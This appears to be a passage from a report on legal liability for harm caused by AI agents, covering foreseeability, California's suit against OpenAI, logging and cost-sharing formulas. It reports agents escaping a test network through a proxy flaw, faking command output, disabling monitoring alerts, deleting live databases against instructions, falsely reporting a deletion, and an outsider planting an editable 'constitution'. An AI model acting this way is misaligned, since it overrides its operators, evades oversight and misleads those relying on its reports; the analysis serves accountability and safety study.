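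In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing those who remained to use AI, and then blaming them for failing to supervise it. Rosner-Uddin reports that the company wanted 80% of its software developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did.

Amazon's explanation is probably accurate, because an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But it may be incomplete, since a bad decision by the agent and an overly broad permission can both contribute to the same outage. "User error" is also an odd description of a failure that Amazon fixed by changing its own rules. The case partly fits Elish's pattern, because the product kept its reputation and the user was blamed. It fits less well because Amazon named no engineer and did change the system.

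### What a team can fairly answer for

An engineer can fairly be held accountable for approving a change when the organisation has made it possible to check that change properly. That depends mainly on how the organisation has configured its tools, what access it has given the agent, how much time reviewers have and whether they can refuse approval.

Whoever administers the team's tools is usually responsible for configuring them. Farrag and Saber identify settings that would enforce the duty to check. A team can require approval from someone other than the person who last changed the code, cancel old approvals when the code changes again, and stop administrators from bypassing the rules. An administrator who leaves all of these off should answer for that before the reviewer does. If an engineer deliberately bypasses a rule the team has set, most of the responsibility moves to the engineer.

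A team can be held to least privilege only to the extent that its infrastructure provider makes clear what each credential can do. Crane says Railway failed to do this for PocketOS.

If an agent opens 40 pull requests a day and each takes 20 minutes to read carefully, one reviewer would need more than 13 hours a day to read them all. A manager who gives one person that job has in effect decided that most of the changes will go unread, and should answer for the result. The manager could instead let automatic checks handle routine changes and leave the reviewer to focus on plans and irreversible actions.

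Authority to refuse means that an engineer can reject a change, or decline to use an agent for a task, without being penalised for slowing the team down. Targets for AI use can undermine this authority, even unintentionally. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Farrag and Saber point out, nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, but the rule would still be sensible for a company to adopt.

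An engineer who has all of this and still approves a destructive command without reading it has been careless, and a blameless review should record that without humiliating anyone. A manager can deal with repeated carelessness separately. In a very small company, the same person may configure the agent, hold the credentials and approve the changes. A founder working alone has no second reviewer and has to rely much more on restricted access and on backups that the agent cannot reach.

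## Whether the harm was foreseeable

Whether an engineer, operator or developer was careless depends partly on what they had reason to expect. Negligence law usually covers only harm of a foreseeable kind. Supporters of fault-based liability think this is fair, because nobody can guard against a danger they have no reason to suspect. Supporters of strict liability object that the rule favours the developers who understand their models least, because harm from an unpredictable system is easier to excuse as unforeseeable.

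Strict liability would not completely end disputes about foreseeability. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), a company blasting in Washington State frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. Blasting is a standard case for strict liability, but the court refused to apply it because the risk of frightening nervous mink is not what makes blasting dangerous. A developer could raise a similar objection if its agent caused a very unusual kind of harm. It could not raise that objection after a break-in if lawmakers had adopted strict liability because of the danger of break-ins.

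### The act and the kind of harm

Suppose the online shop's agent, told to speed up the order page, finds a table called "orders_old", mistakes it for a leftover copy and deletes it. The table holds every order that customers can still return. An engineer who gives an agent full write access to a live database can easily foresee that it may destroy records the shop needs, even though nobody could have predicted this particular deletion. Most courts would consider that enough to make the harm foreseeable.

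The House of Lords drew this distinction in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning an eight-year-old boy. The explosion was a freak event, but anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, so the Post Office was liable.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described, and no formula settles how broad the description should be. Every accident is foreseeable if the harm is described as "an AI agent does damage", but none is if the description includes details such as the name of the database table the agent damaged. Lawyers on each side will choose the description that suits them.

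Whether a court finds harm foreseeable also depends on the evidence before it. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. The owners of a burned wharf lost their case because the trial judge found that the ship's engineers could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships then sued over the same fire, with better evidence of what a competent engineer would have known, and won in 1966. A company may therefore persuade one court that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable but fail to persuade the next, if the second claimant has obtained the company's internal messages.

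### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest test so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

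California Attorney General Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its internal policies. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Bonta's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which objected to making the public pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments".

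Neither claim is for negligence, so Bonta does not have to prove foreseeability the way an injured company would, but it still matters. In California's best-known public nuisance case, over lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 looked for proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. It would also be hard to call a testing practice unfair if nobody could have known that it was dangerous. By contrast, Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state could therefore lose on one and win on the other.

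Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size:

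80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

Courts decide case by case what counts as a violation, and in some cases about misleading statements they have counted each recipient as a separate violation. A million recipients would bring the penalties to $5 billion. The claim that OpenAI deceived the public could therefore cost it far more than the claim that its tests were unsafe.

### What OpenAI allegedly knew

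To show that the harm was foreseeable, California Attorney General Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This shows that the company took the general danger seriously, but warning that criminals might use AI is different from warning that OpenAI's own tests might lead to an attack. The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI knew its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task, and left out the protections it builds into its public products.

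The most specific allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI's August account supports part of this, since an internal team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A company that ignores such a sign knows about the danger, whereas one that misses it may only have been careless. Carelessness is enough for negligence but may not be enough for a claim that depends on knowledge.

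Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the complaint contrasts this figure with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which would leave at least 53 undisclosed. These incidents are evidence that the Hugging Face attack in July was foreseeable only if they happened before it. Fifty earlier incidents would make the attack look almost inevitable. The incidents may also vary in seriousness, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition for its public reports than for its answer to the state.

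OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out how the company would track and disclose misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of the four as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

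A company gets no warning from an incident it hasn't noticed, but negligence also covers what it should have known. Poor monitoring is therefore a weak excuse for ignorance, especially when the company is deliberately testing how well its agents can hack.

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation before suing. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the investigation covered incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models, so it was wider than the Hugging Face attack. Bonta now accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

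### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's public reply does not directly address whether the attack was foreseeable. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI lists what it has done since July: publishing a technical report and a separate independent one, notifying affected organisations, strengthening safeguards across its research systems and creating the disclosure framework.

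These steps count in OpenAI's favour when a judge considers which orders against the company are still needed, but they have little bearing on what it could have foreseen before the attack.

The point about other labs may hurt OpenAI more than it helps. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had too, and it would struggle to argue that the danger came as a surprise. In July the company called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". That can be true even if the problem was already known. Labs have long known that models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was new.

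Common practice is more relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care than to whether the harm was foreseeable. If no lab monitored this sort of test, a court might hesitate to call OpenAI unreasonable for not monitoring it. But courts do not let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather forecast. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI already had monitors it could have run on the tests.

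### What other companies had disclosed

Other labs have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model entered a real company's systems, and the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini did too.

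OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by the middle of July. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, and the reports about Meta and Google followed in August and September. Unless the labs had warned one another privately, these cases could not have put OpenAI on notice. They might even help OpenAI a little, since a mistake seems harder to foresee if several skilled competitors made it too. But they give any lab that runs such a test now a very clear warning.

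Test results published before July are better evidence against OpenAI. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) described a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system instead. OpenAI considered this harmless, and the model did not attack an outside company. Still, it was an early example of a model going around the intended limits of a hacking test to get the answer, and OpenAI had reported it almost two years earlier.

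A developer's test scores mainly show what a model can do. OpenAI's models had at some point solved most of the tasks in ExploitGym, so the company knew they could break into computers. A court would also want evidence that the models might do so without permission. Under the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, knowing about the ability would be enough to require safeguards.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, can show that information about a risk was available. They rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose, and an entry may repeat a mistaken first report. A court could reasonably expect a large developer to follow these collections, but it would be harsh to expect the same of a shop owner.

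### How one accident changes the next case

Each well-publicised accident makes the next one of its kind harder to excuse. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, a customer could plausibly say they had never heard of an agent doing such a thing. When PocketOS lost its database nine months later, a software company had less reason to be surprised that an agent might delete live data, though it could still be surprised by what its token allowed the agent to do. Operators who now leave a powerful credential where an agent can use it have both cases as a warning.

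Known failures of a developer's precautions can also make later failures foreseeable. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that now relies on a single monitor and gives its agents access to that monitor's settings can foresee that the monitor may fail. Officials can also provide notice. After the July attack, a group of state attorneys general warned that similar conduct by OpenAI could seriously endanger the public, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

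Operators can learn only from what developers publish. If the figures in California's complaint are right, OpenAI had at least 53 incidents that no customer or competitor could learn from. Those incidents would make later harm more foreseeable to OpenAI but not to anyone else, which is a good reason for courts to judge developers and operators by different standards.

A warning does not automatically make the next accident someone's fault. Under Hand's formula, new incidents raise the estimated probability of harm (P), which justifies more expensive precautions, but not unlimited ones.

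Hindsight can also make a harm seem more foreseeable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Among others who were told that a flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking it. A jury that has heard about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face may similarly think the signs from May were clearer than they were at the time.

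### What the court would have to decide

The California court would first have to decide how broadly to describe the harm. OpenAI has a reasonable case that the harm was unforeseeable if the description includes secret cooperation among hundreds of agents, but a poor one if the description is unauthorised access by models that it was testing for their ability to gain such access. The broader description seems closer to how courts have treated accidents like the one in Edinburgh.

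The court would then need to establish what OpenAI knew by early July. It would have to date the 80 incidents and find out what the team that noticed the signs in May told other people. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, but this may not help the company much, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work. It is less clear whether a company "knows" something when several employees each know part of it but nobody knows all of it.

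To win the nuisance claim, Bonta must also show a threat to the public at large, although most of the known damage fell on one company. On the deception claim, the court would compare what OpenAI promised about monitoring with what it did. OpenAI could lose that claim even if nobody could have foreseen the attack, because promising to monitor every test is misleading if the company doesn't do it.

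Foreseeability would arise more directly if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence to recover the $100 million it has demanded. The documents that California is trying to obtain would probably be Hugging Face's best evidence.

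## Whether records can show who caused the harm

Internal messages can show what a company expected before an accident. To find out who caused it, investigators also need a record of what the agent did and of the choices that allowed it. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, writes that security teams can say what an agent may do, and asks whether they can prove what it did. Even complete proof of the agent's actions may not settle who should pay, because the harm may have required choices by several companies.

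### What a record has to contain

When an agent deletes a database, the final command shows what destroyed the data, but not who gave the agent its task, which model generated the command or why the server accepted it. Investigators need at least seven pieces of information, and usually no single company holds them all.

| What to record | Who usually holds it | Who could change or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
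| **Instruction:** the request, standing instructions and conversation | Operator; often the tool provider too | Either of them, or the agent if it can edit the files |
| **Model version** and settings | Developer and tool provider | Either of them; the operator may see only a product name |
| **Identity** of whoever sent the command | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider; an agent using a person's credential makes the entry misleading |
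| **Permission** that the credential carried at the time | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider; the operator can also replace the credential afterwards |
| **Command** and its exact time | Tool provider or operator, and infrastructure provider | Each controls its own copy |
| **Approval** | Tool provider or code-hosting platform | Whoever administers the log |
| **Result** | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider |

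Some records are easy to lose by accident. After an AI system deletes data, a sensible engineer cancels its access token immediately. Unless someone has saved the token's settings, nobody may be able to show what it allowed the system to do. An approval record shows that someone clicked to approve an action, but not whether they read the details first.

Both companies should log the command, because a company that alters its own log can't alter the other's. The record of the result should come from the server, not the agent, because agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes faked the output of their commands.

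Engineers can also make tampering visible by storing a hash with each log entry. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so anyone who changes an entry has to recalculate every fingerprint from that point on to hide the change. A company that controls the whole log could do that, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the fingerprints. This method can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

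### Telling an agent from a person

Many agents log in with an employee's credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, compares this to giving another person your password. The log shows the employee's name even when the agent acted, so investigators may be unable to tell which of them was responsible. The foundation's members report that private equity firms have connected AI assistants to their email and document systems in this way.

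The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity and a credential that also identifies the person it works for. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes such a framework, in which people can limit what they delegate and keep a clear chain of accountability.

In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose security guidance many companies follow, outlined a possible project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot plausibly deny what it did (NIST, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine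 logs that trace an action to an agent and then to the person who gave it permission.

In August, NIST staff wrote that shared credentials create "accountability gaps" and that agents need their own identifiers, tied to the user or system operating them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. So far this work consists of a draft and blog posts, and it does not require anyone to keep logs.

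An agent's name is of limited use if its software changes every week. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore proposes short-lived identities tied to a digital signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would check the signature before every critical operation, so the log would show which version acted. That would help a court decide whether a faulty update caused the harm. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and saved notes, and a signature of only the code and model would not reflect changes to them.

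Better identification also reduces users' privacy, because a record of what an agent did often reveals what its user wanted. Flanagan (2026) raises this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between people and agents.

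A separate identity for the agent would have settled little in the PocketOS case, because nobody disputes that the agent sent the command. The companies disagree about the token's design and about who should have limited it.

### A graph of causes

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts organise evidence about such choices in a graph. Each point is a person, an organisation or an AI agent. An arrow from one point to another represents an influence, such as an instruction or a design choice. Each arrow has a label describing what happened and a weight of Heavy, Moderate or Light.

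An agent cannot be liable, so the court examines it only for evidence about the people behind it. The goals it was built to pursue are evidence of what those people intended. Its ability to predict consequences and any warnings it logged are evidence of what they could have foreseen. Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. The court uses all three kinds of evidence to decide how much responsibility each person bears.

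In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Arrows run from the developer and the user to CreatorBot, and another runs from CreatorBot to the copying agents.

Suppose the developer's files show that it rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and gave legal checks a lower priority. They also show that the developer relied on a simple list of blocked sites, even though its tests had found that the agent tended to copy protected material. The developer's arrow would be Heavy. The user's would be Light because the request was innocent, but it would be Heavy if the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The third arrow shows that the copying followed from these earlier choices, and it assigns no blame to CreatorBot.

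The same approach can distinguish a developer from a fine-tuner, someone who trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. If the fine-tuner trained away a safeguard and a deployer then ignored warnings about it, the fine-tuner and the deployer would each have a separate arrow.

This would be useful when four companies are blaming one another, because the court would have to give its reasons for each link. But the graph doesn't produce percentages, so two Heavy arrows could mean equal shares or an 80–20 split. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury. The weights also include a judgement about fault, since an arrow becomes heavier when someone has acted unreasonably.

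Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting a known risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. Read literally, this test for foresight could go too far. Models learn from much of the internet, which describes nearly every kind of accident, so almost everything would be foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts still have to work out the limits.

### The responsibility tensor

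Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to make responsibility something that people can calculate. Provenance here means a record, kept from design through to use, of how an outcome came about. The calculation starts with each party's causal contribution, κ (kappa):

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the actual sequence of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without that party's relevant decisions. If the harm was certain given the actual events, but would have had a 30% chance without the host's decisions, the host's contribution is 0.7.

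A party's responsibility is proportional to κ, but only if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility left over goes to an "institutional layer", the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation but didn't. The definition doesn't fix the size of this remainder, so if the operator could not have foreseen the harm, the formula alone doesn't determine whether its share passes to the other companies or to the institutions.

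The tensor is a table with three dimensions: the parties, the harms and the kinds of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight kinds, including law, ethics, technical standards and everyday engineering practice. Each entry R is a number from 0 to 1. A party's overall share, ρ (rho), is a weighted sum:

ρ(p, ω) = w₁R[p, ω, d₁] + w₂R[p, ω, d₂] + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the host scores 0.6 for practice and 0.2 for standards, while the operator scores 0.2 and 0.6. If practice has a weight of 0.75 and standards 0.25, the host's share is 0.5 and the operator's is 0.3. Swapping the weights gives the host 0.3 and the operator 0.5, although the evidence is the same.

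Using weights assumes that good conduct of one kind can offset a failure of another kind at a fixed rate. Hu and colleagues want the parties to record the weights before deployment, and they treat the choice of weights as an open research problem. They reply to critics that people will disagree about values anyway, and that explicit weights make the disagreement visible. That is a good reason for a regulator to publish its weights, but it doesn't give a stranger whose server an agent has damaged much reason to accept weights that the companies chose among themselves.

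The paper's experiments test something narrower, whether a monitor can read an agent's log partway through a task and predict if the task will fail. The monitors Hu and colleagues built did much better than random guessing on four sets of tasks. In a web-browsing test, a badly aimed search query had a risk score of 0.51 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through the task.

Hu and colleagues then attribute that warning sign to the developer of the search tool, because it didn't set limits on searches. People supplied that duty, which the monitor didn't find in the log. Predicting a failure also doesn't show what would have happened if one company had acted differently. Engineers could rerun the task with one decision changed, but an agent may take different steps each time, and a rare deletion might not happen again in a thousand runs.

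### Dividing a loss of 100

An invented case modelled on PocketOS shows how much the answer depends on the way someone sets up the calculation. The loss requires four conditions:

1. The host issues a token that can delete anything.
2. The operator leaves the token where an agent can read it.
3. The agent uses it to delete the database.
4. The host's server does not ask for confirmation.

Together, these four conditions cause a loss of 20, which represents a day spent restoring a backup. If a fifth condition also holds, that the host keeps the backups on the same volume, the loss rises to 100.

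The loss can't be divided among the conditions by asking how much each one contributed. If any one of the first four had been absent, there would have been no loss, so each accounts for the full 100. The fifth accounts for 80, which brings the total to 480, nearly five times the damage.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids this double counting. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each condition the average increase in the loss at the moment it joins. The fifth condition increases the loss only when it joins last, which happens in one order out of five:

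80 × 1/5 = 16

The other four are equally necessary, so they divide the rest equally:

(100 − 16) ÷ 4 = 21

The host controlled three of the five conditions, so its share is 21 + 21 + 16 = 58. The operator's share is 21. The remaining 21 is for the agent's action, and the developer and tool provider would have to divide it.

The host's lawyer could reply that the broad token and the missing confirmation were one decision, to let anyone with a token delete things immediately. That would leave four conditions instead of five. The backups would account for 80 ÷ 4 = 20, and each of the others for about 26.7. The host's total would fall to about 47, although nothing about the accident had changed.

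Other ways of counting are just as easy to defend:

| How to count the conditions | Host | Operator | Developer and tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate conditions | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Broad token and missing confirmation as one | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| One condition for each column | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Five conditions, plus the operator's lack of a separate backup | 50 | 31.7 | 18.3 |

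The last row assumes that a separate backup would also have kept the loss to 20. The missing backup belongs on the list only if the operator ought to have had one. Without a view about what people ought to have done, the list would have to include the countless people who could have prevented the loss and didn't.

The Shapley value also does not account for what each precaution would have cost. It treats a cheap confirmation step and an expensive redesign alike if both would have prevented the deletion, whereas Hand's formula for negligence treats them very differently. A court therefore has to decide who owed which duties before it calculates causal shares. The calculation can then help the court check that its percentages are consistent.

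### When several agents are involved

Causes are harder to trace when agents influence one another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February study of this with six agents running on two models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail, for example by impersonating an agent's owner.

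The paper describes eleven cases of failure. In one, someone other than its owner asked an agent called Ash to delete a secret. Ash reset the email account and reported that the secret was gone, but the data was still recoverable. Anyone relying on Ash's report would have been wrong about what happened.

In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to save a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had then caused harm, its log might have led investigators only as far as the first agent. They would have needed the first agent's records to find the outsider.

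A study like this shows that a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Shapira and colleagues had unusually good records and published the full chat logs. They could reconstruct what Ash did, but they left open whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the owner, the makers of the agent framework or the model's developer. They conclude that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. That seems too pessimistic for Ash's case, since a court could ask who let an agent run commands without restriction and without a reliable way to recognise its owner. But the court would have to judge each party's duties, and the chat logs don't record those.

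### Inferring fault without opening the model

Courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as in Anat Lior's example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, so some evidence may be unnecessary. In a case like PocketOS, the token's settings, the server's log and the location of the backups would show most of what the host and operator did. A court would need to examine the model's internal calculations mainly to decide the developer's share of the responsibility, and even then test results might be more useful.

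Judges have long inferred carelessness from how an accident happened. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the English court presumed that the warehouse owner had been careless. This reasoning normally requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm, but when an AI agent deletes a database, several companies share that control.

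In the California case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses involved, leaving them to explain what had happened. The operator of a hosted agent is in a similar position to the patient if its suppliers hold the logs, so a court might treat the suppliers the same way. But later courts have applied *Ybarra* cautiously, because it can make people liable who did nothing wrong.

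### Making companies keep the evidence

A company that holds the records may misreport them. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a self-driving car run by Cruise. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, the car's software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

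American companies already have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about the Hugging Face incident. A federal court can tell the jury to assume that destroyed electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit usually has no such consequence.

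The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The department could then order a company to restrict or shut down a system, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the data a system sends out about its own operation. The department could also demand documents and inspect the company's premises. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

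*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill would preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures", but the text requires preservation only after an emergency order. Until then, a company could delete routine logs unless another law prohibited it. The bill also doesn't define telemetry, and investigators could not recreate what an agent did from its weights without its instructions and conversation.

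The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion should end when agents leave the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". In late November it was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

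The reports would give victims limited help. Under the bill, public-records laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit, so a victim would still have to sue and ask the company for it. The duty to preserve evidence would also fall on the company offering the AI system, not on a separate host that only received its commands. In a case like PocketOS, the duty would not cover the server log, the token's settings or the backup records.

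## Safeguards built in from the start and safeguards added later

After an accident, good records can show which company left out a safeguard. Few of the safeguards that would have helped in the three incidents were new. Engineers were using limited-permission credentials, test copies and off-site backups long before anyone gave AI agents access to computer systems. It is less clear whether companies save anything by installing safeguards before release, or can reasonably wait until they see how customers use the product.

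### Telling a model not to do something

Jason Lemkin warned Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr, and it kept changing the code. To the model, a warning like this is just more text to process. Better models follow instructions more reliably, but small failure rates add up. If an agent breaks an instruction in one task out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tasks is:

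1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If an agent's database login doesn't include the right to delete, the server refuses every delete command, whether the model forgot an instruction not to delete, misread it or obeyed a malicious one hidden in a file. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, part of the data company's manual for its coding agent, warns that the classifier in auto mode makes probabilistic decisions and can be wrong, whereas the access rules for each account apply to every query. Cursor describes its approval settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

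A warning can even make matters worse. Prisma, a database software company, describes how a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. When a warning blocks an automated run, the error message includes the option that turns the warning off. A person might read that message and stop, but an agent trying to finish its task is likely to use the option.

Prisma's tool now refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents, and Railway has a file-deletion command that agents cannot run at all. Both rules work only if the software recognises that an agent is running the command. This makes them weaker than withholding permission to delete the data, because an agent may go unrecognised or find another route to the same data.

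Even a firm limit covers only the actions its designers thought of. Despite its name, Cursor's External-File Protection setting did not fully protect files outside the project. After a user's agent deleted a documents folder, a reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explained that the setting restricted the agent's editing tools but not its terminal commands.

Instructions are still useful for decisions that permissions can't encode. A server can stop an agent from deleting tables, but it can't determine whether a table called "orders_old" is really out of date.

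### Limiting what an agent can reach

An operator can apply *least privilege* only if the infrastructure provider offers narrow credentials. Railway has a connection for AI tools that lets the customer log in through a browser and pick the projects the tool may reach. The token is short-lived and is never stored in a file. An agent using this connection can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and one that finds an old token can avoid the connection altogether. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he writes that such an agent cannot "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools. New tokens are easy to restrict, but narrowing a token that customers' programs already use can break those programs.

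*Separate test and live environments* let an agent experiment on data that nobody needs. A platform that supplies both can separate them for every customer. Replit now stops its agent from modifying the live database and lets it read the data only through a copy. Some risk remains when a customer publishes a new version of an app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, which can include deleting tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a customer who can't code may not know what they are approving.

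Replit separated development and production databases late, which made the change hard for some customers. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, one customer reported that a database full of real users' data was now labelled "Development Database" and asked where the production database was. Owners of some older apps that began as copies of other apps had to move to a new database by 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, or risk downtime and permanent data loss. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* tells some of them to export their data with terminal commands and to plan a maintenance window if people are still using the app, which is a lot to ask of people who chose Replit because they had no coding skills.

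Isolated test networks keep a dangerous experiment away from other people's computers, and whoever runs the test has to install them. Tests often need to download software, so engineers may leave one controlled route open instead of isolating the network completely. OpenAI did this with a package proxy, a server that fetches software for the test machines. According to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. A local copy of the necessary software would have removed the need for the route. Adding isolation late rarely affects outside customers, but researchers may have to rebuild tests that rely on the internet.

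### Making mistakes reversible

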